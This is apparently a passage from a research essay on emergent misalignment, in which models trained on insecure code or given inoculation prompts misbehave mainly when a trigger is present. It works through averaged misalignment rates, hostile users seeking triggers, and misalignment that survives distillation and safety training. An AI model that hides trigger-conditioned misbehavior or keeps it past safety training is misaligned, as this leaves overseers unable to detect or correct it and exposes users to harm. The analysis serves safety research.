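A developer could reply that a model which misbehaves only under rare prompts is much better than one that misbehaves everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues agree that these remedies can be worth using, since they often lower the misalignment rate with the trigger as well as without it. If a fraction $f$ of conversations contain the trigger, the overall rate is

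$$R = f\,r_{\text{with}} + (1-f)\,r_{\text{without}}$$

GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time in general contexts and 65% of the time in coding contexts. Diluting the data reduced these rates to under 0.4% and about 22%. The two coding rates are only roughly comparable because the prompts may not have been identical. If 1% of conversations involve code, the overall rate falls from about 20% to 0.6%. If half of them do, it falls from about 43% to 11%, and few developers would release a model with that rate.

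The Hitler persona shows how hiding a trait can make things worse. Inoculation changed how often the persona appeared from 31% to almost 100% when the inoculation prompt was present and almost zero when it was absent. This lowers the average rate only if the prompt is present in less than about 31% of the conversations that use the distinctive format.

Averages are also the wrong measure when someone can choose the prompt. A hostile user needs to find a trigger only once, and even one bad action by an agent with access to important files may be unacceptable. The argument for relying on averages is stronger if the developer controls the system prompt or can block the trigger, as with a password. It is also stronger if the trigger is an explicit request for malicious behavior that already worked on the original model, because training has then added no new weakness.

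A distilled student may encounter the trigger often, because a developer who distils programming skill from a malicious teacher will use the student mostly for programming, where the prompts resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues report a similar pattern in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, where up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some agent tests after safety training on chat.
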